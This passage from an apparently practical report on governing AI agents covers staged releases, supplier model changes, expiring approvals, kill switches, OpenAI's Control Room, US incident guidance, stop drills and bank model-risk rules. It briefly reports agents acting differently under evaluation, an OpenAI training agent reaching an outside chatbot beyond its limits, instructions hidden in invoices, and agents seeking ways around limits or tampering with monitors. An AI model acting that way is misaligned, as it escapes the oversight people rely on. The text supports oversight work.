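The AI Act's exception for planned changes works similarly, but the FDA reviews the plan, while most providers under Annex III of the Act assess their own. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects how often they must repeat it. A provider could therefore write a plan so broad that almost any update fits. Even a careful plan covers only one product. In the hospital example, the risk score update follows such a plan and still disturbs the ward system.

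A deployer can use the same idea for its own approvals. The bank could agree in advance that the refund agent's owner may correct the wording of the agent's messages without asking anyone, but must seek approval for a new model or tool.

### A procedure for releasing a change

Suppose the refund agent's supplier offers a newer model. The bank first records the current and proposed versions of the model and of the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, filters and stored memory, because any of these can alter what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues recommend taking dated snapshots of this state. Without them, staff cannot distinguish a real change from the ordinary variation in an agent's behaviour.

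Next, the bank tests the new version on its own past cases, since the supplier's tests may not resemble them. Say it has 500 cases in which staff have agreed on the right answer. The old version gets 480 right and the new one 485. That net gain of five could mean the new version fixed 15 cases and broke 10 that the old one got right. If all ten involve disputed accounts, the bank should not use the new version for disputed accounts.

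The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so a good test result is not enough. After testing, the bank therefore releases the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of customers and has staff check every refund it makes.

The size of that share determines how quickly the bank can learn anything. Suppose the agent makes 400 refunds a day, and 1% are wrong with the old version. A fault in the new version would raise this to 3%. Before the trial, the bank sets the number of wrong refunds at which it will go back to the old version:

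| Trial | Refunds checked | Go back at | Chance of catching the fault | Chance of rejecting a version as good as the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of refunds for a week | 140 | 4 wrong | 61% | 5% |
| 20% for a week, or 5% for four weeks | 560 | 10 wrong | 97% | 6% |

A quick trial on a few customers is therefore weak evidence that the new version has no modest fault. If the new version were faulty, the larger trial would produce about 17 wrong refunds, compared with 84 in a week of full release. The bank should set the limits beforehand because a team that has spent months on a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

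The bank can also give the new version authority in stages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend phased deployment with gradually increasing access and autonomy. The new version might at first only propose refunds, then issue refunds of up to €10, and later up to the usual €50.

If the results stay within the limits, the bank widens the release and keeps checking. As when checking for slow decline, it should also compare each version with the one it originally approved, because eight updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point lower it by four points in total.

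If the results are bad, the bank goes back to the earlier version. The agencies recommend building in the ability to do this, but it works only if the supplier still offers the old version and that version can read the records the new one has created. The bank should test the rollback before the release. A rollback can also make a failure worse, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012, when staff responded to a trading failure by removing new code from the seven servers on which it worked correctly.

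### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small data file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file passed the company's tests.

The file contained patterns of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. The patterns were defined with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. In the tests, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon did not need the missing value and the mismatch went unnoticed. A separate program that checked new files was also written as if Falcon supplied 21 values. The new file was the first to require a specific match in the 21st field, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

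CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company relied partly on the trouble-free release of four earlier sets of patterns of this type when it released the new ones. But the earlier patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the new ones were safe.

The file was available for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. The number of Windows computers connected to Falcon took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

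CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But neither precaution covered these data files, which the company sent out quickly to respond to new attacks.

After the failure, CrowdStrike began testing every new set of patterns and releasing it in stages. Each set now goes to a small "canary" group first, then to successively larger groups. Between stages, the company collects data on how the computers are running and withdraws the update if it finds problems. Customers can choose when and where they receive these updates, and can subscribe to notes describing them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company published its analysis less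 than three weeks after the failure, too early to show how well the new stages work in practice.

The CrowdStrike crash is evidence about software operations rather than AI models, since the file contained fixed patterns, which CrowdStrike distinguishes from Falcon's AI. A crash is also obvious within minutes, while a refund agent that has become slightly too generous may go undetected for weeks. The gap in CrowdStrike's staged releases is more relevant to AI systems, because a bank that insists on a fixed version of a model can still receive new instructions, filters or tool descriptions from its supplier. These can change what an agent does just as much as a new model version could.

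### When a supplier changes a hosted model without notice

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can replace it without the deployer doing anything. Schnurr finds the AI Act "largely silent" on how companies should tell each other about modifications. A deployer therefore needs the right to notice in its contract. The bank could ask its supplier for:

- a fixed version that the supplier will not change or withdraw before an agreed date
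- advance notice of changes to instructions, filters and tools as well as the model
- a period when both versions are available, so that the bank can run its trial and go back if necessary
- a version number with every response, which the bank can keep in its logs.

CrowdStrike's new controls show that a supplier can give customers this kind of choice even for urgent updates. Some model suppliers also let customers select dated versions. A small firm may have to accept standard terms, though, and a supplier may reasonably refuse to delay a security fix for one customer.

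A deployer without these rights can still look for unannounced changes by giving the system the same test cases every day. Suppose the bank uses 200 cases, and on a normal day the agent decides about four of them differently because its answers vary slightly. If an alarm sounds at 12 differences, chance will trigger it about once every three years. An update that changes the decision in 10% of cases would trigger it on about 98% of days. When the alarm sounds, the bank can lower the agent's refund limit until it has tested the new version. The test will miss changes that affect only situations the 200 cases don't cover, so the bank should add new kinds of cases as they arise.

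### Approvals that expire

Release procedures do not catch growth in volume, because it happens without a release. *Compliance Is Not Control* distinguishes between authority that an organisation granted correctly in the past and authority that still suits present conditions. The article gives no evidence of how often correctly granted authority stops being suitable, but if approvals expire, someone at least has to check whether it still is.

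The approval should state the conditions it depends on. For the refund agent, these might be an average of no more than 200 refunds a day, personal customers only, a named model version and no other system that relies on the agent's output. The approval would end after a year, or earlier if any of these conditions no longer held. To renew it, the owner would have to provide current volumes, new test results and a list of faults since the last approval, because a signature alone would give the bank very little information.

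Software has to enforce the end date, for instance by making the payment system reject refunds from an agent whose approval has lapsed. If a lapse stops the agent completely, the owner will be under pressure to renew the approval without a proper review. The bank could instead let the agent continue to propose refunds, which staff then pay. A company with 100 AI systems has about two renewals a week if approvals last a year, and nearly eight if they last three months, so it makes sense to keep the shorter period for systems with the most authority.

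*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a public version of this idea. An authority would score each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A system that met the minimum on every score would receive a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date and any conditions written so that software could check them. The authority could revoke the certificate after an incident or an unapproved change, and insurers could refuse to cover systems without one.

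Nobody appears to have tried the approval rule. Saparning calls the paper a "Paper Blueprint" and reports no trial, no scored system and no values for the minimum scores. The central formula is also inconsistent. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet the rule approves systems whose scores are high enough. Read literally, it would pass a more dangerous system more easily. Saparning presumably means a high score to indicate low risk, but does not say so.

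Saparning also claims too much for the digital signatures. They can show that nobody has altered an audit report since the authority issued the certificate, but not that the report was true. A deployer can still use the more modest part of the proposal internally, by writing approvals in a form that its payment system can check before each refund.

### Whether repeated approval delays fixes and improvements

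Every trial keeps most customers on the old version for longer. Suppose a new version of the refund agent would cut the share of wrong refunds from 1% to 0.5%. During a one-week trial on 20% of refunds, the other 80% would include about 11 wrong refunds that the new version would have avoided. If the new version instead had the fault described earlier, the trial would prevent about 45 wrong refunds that week. On these numbers alone, the trial is worthwhile if more than about one in five new versions is faulty.

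Most suppliers' updates are probably better than that, so the objection is stronger than advocates of careful release tend to admit. But the calculation assumes a modest fault. If the new version got half of its refunds wrong, the trial would prevent about 1,100 wrong refunds in the same week. Staged release mainly protects against rare, serious faults like this, which a much shorter trial can reveal.

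Schnurr warns that an overly broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage providers and deployers from improving their systems. The research programme behind the paper received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer reassessments, although Schnurr is solely responsible for the paper's conclusions. As a compromise, Schnurr proposes allowing routine updates and checking periodically whether many small ones have added up to a substantial modification. That would limit delay, but a harmful update could remain in use until the next check.

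Delay is most dangerous when attackers are exploiting a flaw. The bank could install the fix on one copy of the agent, watch it for half an hour and then install it on the rest. If half an hour is too long to leave the flaw open, the bank could pause the agent or remove the permission the attackers are using, and then test the fix. Changes that only reduce what an agent can do rarely need approval beforehand, but someone should check afterwards that the changes have not left customers' cases unfinished.

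An emergency fix still needs a review, perhaps within two working days. If nobody completes the review in time, the software should keep the fix and lower the agent's limits until someone does. Automatically restoring the old version, as the software might after an ordinary update, would reopen the flaw.

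## Stopping a system and recovering from its actions

Once monitoring reveals a serious fault, someone has to stop the system and then deal with what it has already done. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so they don't have the single off button that the term "kill switch" suggests. Companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence.

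"Kill switch" can mean stopping the model from producing output, ending the agent's process (the running program that carries out the model's requests), revoking the agent's credentials, cutting its network connection, or cancelling actions it has already sent to other systems.

### A mistaken payment

Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices starts to ignore decimal points. At 2 p.m. an accountant notices that it has paid a supplier €4,800 instead of €48.00, and the bank has already sent the money. Six more wrong payments, worth €22,000, are waiting in the payment system, which will pass them to the bank at 4 p.m. The agent is still working through invoices. The table shows what happens if the company does only one of the five things:

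| Act | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's output | The agent decides on no new payments | The program around the model carries out requests it has already received |
| End the agent's process | That program submits nothing more | A schedule starts the agent again |
| Revoke its credentials | The payment system refuses new log-ins from the agent | A session that is already open keeps working |
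| Cut its network connection | The agent's computer can't reach the payment system | Copies of the agent on other computers carry on |
| Cancel its actions | The six waiting payments never reach the bank | The agent submits new ones |

The payment system has already accepted the waiting payments, so the €22,000 will leave at 4 p.m. unless the company cancels them. The company should therefore freeze the queue first and then revoke the agent's credentials, so that no new payments join it.

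Stopping the system cannot reverse the €4,800 payment. The company can ask its bank to recall the payment, but once the supplier has the money, the company may have to rely on the supplier to return the extra €4,752.

A process often keeps running for a time after someone tells it to stop. *Cancel a job*, a documentation page from Galtea, which makes software for testing AI products, describes one common design. Cancelling removes a waiting job from the queue, but a running job stops only at its next checkpoint, and the work it has already done stays in place. If the payment agent checked for a stop signal only after every 20 invoices, it could make up to 20 more payments after someone pressed stop.

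ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, lists separate steps for stopping one of its agents. Administrators can stop the plans it is executing, switch off the trigger that starts it, and set its status to "Off", which prevents new runs from starting. Going by this description, an administrator who changed only the status might leave a current run going. Another ServiceNow product, AI Control Tower, lets administrators pause or disable agents centrally. These details come from ServiceNow itself, and nobody appears to have checked independently how fast or how reliably the steps work.

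Credentials can be hard to revoke because only the service that issued a key can cancel it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity security. One of its examples is OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for AI suppliers had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Switching off OpenCode would not have disabled those keys, so each user had to cancel them with the supplier. The sponsored article suggests that organisations measure how quickly they can list every credential an agent can use. This is a sensible test despite BeyondTrust's commercial interest, and a good register would make it easy to pass.

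Disconnecting one computer may also fail to contain an AI agent that has access to several tools and connected services. Participants gave this warning at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted more work on containment based on an agent's permissions, which would restrict the agent wherever it runs.

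### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public account of a working stop mechanism concerns Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. It can stop model output for any job on the company's research computers. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts, and attaches that number to every request it sends to a model. Before answering, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job.

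According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an OpenAI job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after the order to stop. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains why OpenAI put the check in the inference engines. Researchers write their own code for experiments and change it often, whereas the code that runs the models is uniform and centrally managed. The stop therefore works even if an experiment's code is broken. It also lets other jobs continue as normal (Clubic, *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*).

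The 35-second shutdown stops only model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process may keep running without it. A command that the process had already sent to another computer could presumably still take effect. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI has other ways of withdrawing the models it offers to customers, but has not said how long they take.

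Most importantly, the figure leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, an OpenAI agent in training found a way to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

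A faster switch would hardly have shortened that delay. At 30 refunds a minute of €200 each, the online shop's refund agent could pay out €3,500 in 35 seconds but €900,000 in two and a half hours. Control Room would help in such a case if the monitor itself sent the stop order, which OpenAI now allows for serious alerts.

OpenAI already had a rule that its teams should pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The September run continued for five times as long. Even 30 minutes would be too long for the refund agent, which could pay out €180,000 in that time. If a pause does little harm, the person on duty should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards.

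All the figures for Control Room come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results and has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped jobs.

Most deployers don't run the models they use, so they can't copy the design exactly. A deployer can instead send all its agents' requests to models and tools through one gateway, and stop the agents by refusing those requests. If an agent runs inside a supplier's software, the supplier has to provide a way to stop it, and the deployer should find out how long stopping takes before signing the contract.

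### The US incident guidance

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The document's title uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. An ordinary retailer is therefore outside the main audience but can use much of the advice.

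The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, such as an unauthorised payment, and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If an attacker caused the agent's action, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice, the agencies count the action as instructed and so do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is useful for research into how models behave, but the accountant can't know at 2 p.m. which kind of fault it is, so a deployer should use the same stop for both.

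The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices, which fall into five stages. The last column applies them to the company in the example:

| Stage | Main recommendations | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, build ways to stop agents quickly, run drills | Give whoever is on duty the right to stop it |
| Detect | Monitor every layer and keep agents away from the monitors | Compare bank payments with the original invoices |
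| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials | Save its records, then pause other agents that read invoices |
| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | Test the new check on the faulty invoices |
| Report | Tell affected parties, and the authorities where the law requires it | Tell the supplier and the bank |

The advice to pause similar agents is easy to overlook, but if the fault is in the software that reads invoices, an agent in another department may be making the same mistake without having set off an alarm. Ending an agent's process may erase evidence held in memory. If copying the memory takes a few seconds and the agent can do little harm in that time, the company should copy it first. Otherwise it should stop the agent immediately and rely on the logs.

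TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, argues that the guidance focuses too much on AI laboratories. None of the outside organisations that the laboratories' agents had affected was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article also objects that the layers the agencies want monitored do not include the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. This is a fair criticism of the guidance on detection, but the agencies do recommend revoking credentials as part of the response.

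The agencies' document is expert advice, and no organisation has yet published results from following it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its core guidance on incident response and may add a part on AI systems that malfunction or take unintended actions.

### A stop drill

The agencies recommend drills but leave the details to each organisation. A useful drill starts with an event that looks like a real fault. The company with the payment agent could submit a false invoice from a test supplier whose bank account it owns, then have the agent pay the invoice €1 at a time. Staff should know that drills take place but not when.

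A drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.00 | The agent makes the first false payment |
| 10.07 | The alarm sounds |
| 10.11 | The person on duty orders a stop |
| 10.12 | The model stops producing output |
| 10.16 | An administrator revokes the agent's credentials |
| 10.31 | The payment system accepts the last false payment |

The detection time is 7 minutes and the stopping time is 24 minutes. Measuring only from the order to the end of model output would give a stopping time of one minute. For the last 15 minutes, a program that the agent had started was still logged in to the payment system, because its session stayed valid after the administrator revoked the credentials. The company can now shorten sessions or find out how to end them.

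Next, staff check what access the agent still has. They try the old credentials from the agent's computer and look for scheduled restarts, sub-agents and keys stored elsewhere. They also watch the bank account until the next day, because a post-dated payment would not show up immediately.

For the recovery part, staff list and correct every payment since 10.00. For the manual fallback, they do the agent's work themselves. At 10 minutes per invoice, one clerk can process 40 invoices a day in 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent's volume has since grown to 400 invoices a day, the same work needs about nine clerks, and the organisation can no longer carry out the fallback it documented.

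A company in that position could decide in advance which invoices must go out on time and leave the others until the agent is working again. US operators of power and water systems plan in a similar way under *CI Fortify*, a programme CISA launched in May 2026. They set targets for the service they must maintain while cut off from other networks. They also rehearse switching to manual operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The programme concerns cyberattacks, not faulty AI, and a waterworks is more likely than an office to have equipment that people can operate by hand. But a plan needs testing in either place, because "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work", as Matthew Rogers of CISA put it in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

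Rogers also warned that short, isolated tests can give false confidence. A discussion around a table is even more limited. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about the failure of a fictional AI system. Managers can use it to practise difficult decisions cheaply, but they won't discover, for example, that a session stays open for 15 minutes after someone revokes the credentials.

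When a company estimates its largest possible loss, it should use the time from its slowest drill rather than the average, and add a margin. After five drills, if conditions stay the same, there is a one in six chance that the next stop will take longer than any of them. At least one drill should take place at night or at a weekend, when fewer people are available.

### Recovery and restart

After an incident, the company has to fix the agent and correct its actions. Restoring the previous day's backup can make matters worse, even though it looks like the simplest way to do this. If the agent made 30 correct payments that morning before the fault began, the backup lists those invoices as unpaid, so the restarted agent pays them again.

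Going through the actions one by one is safer. The company leaves the 30 correct payments alone, cancels the six in the queue and records the €4,752 as money the supplier owes it. It then looks for other systems that used the wrong figures. A program that forecasts cash, for example, may have delayed a different supplier's payment because the account seemed low.

The US agencies want organisations, before restarting an agent, to rebuild its software from a version they have verified, fix the weakness and check that monitors, logs, access limits and stop mechanisms work. They also recommend replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, so asking the agent to read the same invoice again is a weak test. The company should instead send the recorded request for €4,800 to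 the payment system and see whether the new check refuses it.

Someone then has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and record the decision. It often makes sense to restart the system with less authority than before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then added tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after the September incident and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The payment agent could similarly return with a limit of €500 per invoice until it has handled a few hundred correctly.

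### When the monitoring or approval service fails

The software that should trigger a stop can itself fail. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies call for a shutdown policy that covers monitor outages and tampering. Control Room is designed to "fail closed", which means that if the service goes down for any reason, the inference engines refuse every request until it returns. At the time of the announcement, this already applied to all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models.

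Stopping agents whenever the monitor fails, known as failing closed, removes an incentive to tamper with it. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid monitoring by disabling the monitor. The company therefore needs a simple, separate program that checks for a signal from the monitor every minute and stops the agent after, for example, three missed signals.

The drawback is that a broken monitor then interrupts useful work. A monitor that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, and if 20 agents depend on it, they all stop together. The payment agent can usually wait, since few invoices are due within the hour. A customer-service agent could keep answering questions but lose its permission to issue refunds.

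If the approval service fails, requests should stay on hold, but a buyer shouldn't face 60 old requests at once when the service comes back. Requests could expire after a day, and the agent would then have to check whether the goods are still needed before asking again.

Staff also have to be able to stop an agent during a wider breakdown. If they can reach the stop control only through the company's normal log-in system, they can't use it when that system is down. The company could give them another route by arranging with its bank for named employees to freeze payments by telephone.

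### Whether governments should require a kill switch

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. The bill would also require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance on a personal website. It was still in committee in September (The Next Web, 2026).

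The case for such a law is that a company may hesitate to stop a system it has spent heavily on, even when outsiders bear the risk. OpenAI's confusion in September suggests that hesitation can be harmful even without a commercial motive. A legal requirement would also make companies build the mechanism before they need it.

That requirement seems more useful than the power to issue orders. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI noticed the attack too late for an official to order a stop. An order would help more with a danger that lasts for weeks, or with a company that refuses to act.

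An order to shut down a widely used model would stop all customers' agents that depend on it, including those that work properly. Deployers in Europe can face this risk too. Goryachev notes that since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to request measures up to and including the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market. A deployer can shut down only its own use of a supplier's model. Its contract should specify what the supplier will stop on request and how much warning the supplier will give of a wider shutdown.

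### When stopping does more harm than the fault

The strongest objection to kill switches concerns systems that other work depends on. Suppose a bank's fraud system wrongly blocks every train ticket purchase, which affects 3,000 customers a day. Switching it off would let those customers buy tickets, but fraud would then cost the bank €300,000 a day.

A selective stop is much better here. The bank could exempt train tickets of up to €200 from the check while it repairs the fault. If that allowed €5,000 of extra fraud a day, it would cost one-sixtieth as much as stopping the whole system. The bank could also keep an older set of fixed rules ready in case it has to shut the whole system down, and regularly test how much fraud those rules catch.

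A selective stop isn't possible if the bank doesn't know which purchases the fault affects, or if the supplier offers only an on/off setting. It is dangerous if an agent is looking for ways around its limits, because the agent may use whatever access remains. In that case a full stop is usually right, even though it interrupts good work.

A tested fallback may also be missing. The staff who once did the work may have left, the company may have dismantled the old software, or the workload may have grown beyond what people can handle. Organisations often lose their fallback gradually because nobody has to approve losing it. If a drill shows that the fallback is gone, the organisation should restore it or reduce its reliance on the AI system.

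Some work can't pause. If a hospital relies on an AI system to notice when patients deteriorate, switching it off leaves them unwatched until nurses take over. This makes it difficult to meet the AI Act's requirement that a stop button halt a high-risk system in a safe state. Before the hospital starts using the system, it should decide who may order a stop and how many extra nurses that person can bring to the ward within minutes.

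## Who is responsible, what it costs and whether management systems work

Naming the person who may stop a hospital's AI system achieves little if that person has a strong reason not to stop it. An organisation also has to decide who limits the total authority of its AI systems, who answers for each system, who checks the systems and who tells the board about problems.

### Assigning the decisions

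At the retailer, the arrangement might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much all systems together may commit in a day | The board, on the finance director's advice | No single department sees the total |
| What each system may do within that total | The system's owner, such as the head of purchasing | The owner knows the work and answers for the results |
| Whether to stop a system now | Whoever is on duty | The fault may not wait for a manager |
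| Whether the limits and records are accurate | An auditor who doesn't work for the owner | Owners can easily miss their own mistakes |
| What to report to the board | The auditor, with the owner's comments | An owner has a reason to play down problems |

Even if every AI system has an owner, no one may be responsible for a risk that spans several systems. Suppose the head of purchasing owns the agent that adds suppliers and the head of accounts owns the agent that pays them. A forged invoice could lead the first agent to add a fake supplier and the second to pay it, and neither head can answer for that whole process. The finance director should be responsible for it, because only the director can change the limits on both agents.

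One page could give the board the information it needs: the total limits compared with the board's ceilings, the exceptions managers granted, the time taken by the slowest stop drill, and every serious fault and who noticed it. If customers notice more faults than the monitoring software detects, the board should ask why.

### When the person who can stop a system is judged on its output

Suppose the retailer's warehouse manager is allowed to stop the purchasing agent, and earns a €1,000 bonus for each month in which goods arrive on time. An alarm sounds, and there is a 20% chance that it signals a fault that will cost the company €50,000 by the evening. Pausing the agent to investigate would cost the company €4,000 in delayed sales and the manager the bonus.

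If the agent keeps running, the company's expected loss is €10,000 (20% of €50,000), so it should accept the €4,000 cost of a pause. But pausing would certainly cost the manager €1,000, while the cost of a fault would come out of the purchasing department's budget. Even an honest manager may let the agent run, because four out of five alarms are false and it is easy to believe that this one is too.

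Each unnecessary pause also makes the next pause less likely, because everyone in the warehouse sees the delayed goods but not the loss that a justified pause prevented.

The company could leave hours lost to a pause out of the bonus calculation, or let anyone on duty stop the agent but require someone from outside the department to approve the restart. If the decision to pause goes to a person with no stake in output, that person may stop the agent too readily. On these figures, a pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 4,000 ÷ 50,000, or 8%. Writing that threshold into the instructions for each alarm makes the decision depend less on who is on duty.

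An auditor can check whether the manager uses the authority to stop the agent by looking at how the manager responded to past alarms. If one alarm in five signals a real fault, and the manager has let the agent run through 30 alarms in a row, the chance that all 30 were false is only about one in 800.

The figures are invented, and no study appears to have measured how often managers leave faulty AI systems running to protect their targets. Bank supervisors recognise the general problem, and their guidance has divided these roles the longest.

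### How US banks manage models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. They call the risk of losses from wrong or misused estimates "model risk". In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing this risk. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it.

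Suppose a bank's model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes what sound practice would involve:

- **Inventory.** The bank records the model with enough information to understand its risk, both alone and together with other models. Several models may fail at once if they rely on the same data or assumptions.
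- **Validation.** Before first use, people with the right expertise examine the model's design, data and limitations. Later they compare its predictions with what happened. The model predicts 300 defaults, so 380 would be too many to put down to chance, and the bank would have to find out whether the model or the economy had changed.
- **Limits.** If the bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, it can restrict what staff use it for or watch it more closely.
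- **Review.** The bank monitors the model as customers and markets change. Internal auditors check whether the whole process is rigorous, without repeating the validation themselves.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The guidance expects banks to define accountability clearly where incentives conflict, such as between the team that builds a model and the team that validates it.

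The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit model but not an agent that refunds fees. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the excluded tools are still subject to the general expectations for banks' risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

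The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which it introduced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to vendor risk, and sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. The tiers depend on seven factors, including how reversible an action is and how much the system does without a person, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Technical sophistication matters less, and the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

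This fits agents much better than the April guidance does, with one important exception. The April guidance treats assessing models in aggregate as sound practice, but the OCC says its new framework does not imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk. Official guidance therefore encourages US banks to assess the combined risk of their older models, but not of their agents.

The framework creates no new requirements either, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that supervisors were asking banks whether they had kill switches. By October, they were also asking what stops agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed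 sources.

### How the UK approach differs

In the UK, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out expectations for banks approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that reduce model risk, such as restrictions on use. Each bank's board approves the overall approach, and a named senior manager is accountable for it.

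| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly covered | Those with more than $30 billion in assets | Those with approval to use internal models for capital |
| Status | Guidance that supervisors do not enforce | Supervisory expectations |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded, with a separate OCC framework for examiners | Not excluded |

The PRA and the Bank of England describe the UK principles as technology-agnostic and say they deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. Applying the principles to agents still takes interpretation. The PRA (2025) discussed with 21 firms how they apply to AI and machine learning.

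Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed a full survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results describe only the firms that took part.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. Some added it only after deployment, and others did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed.

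Other organisations can copy the inventory, the independent challenge and the attention to shared causes of failure. Validation is harder to apply to agents. A bank can compare a credit model's estimates with later defaults, but an agent takes many kinds of action, often with no single right answer. Steptoe points out that changing an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the model stays the same, so a validation report can be out of date as soon as someone adds a tool.

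The guidance is also based on the judgement of experienced supervisors rather than on a trial. Neither the US nor the UK documents report whether banks that follow these practices lose less money because of their models.

### Whether certified organisations do better

Other industries offer better evidence on whether formal procedures change outcomes. A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities, checks and reviews, and an outside auditor can certify that it meets a published standard. Researchers can then compare certified organisations with uncertified ones.

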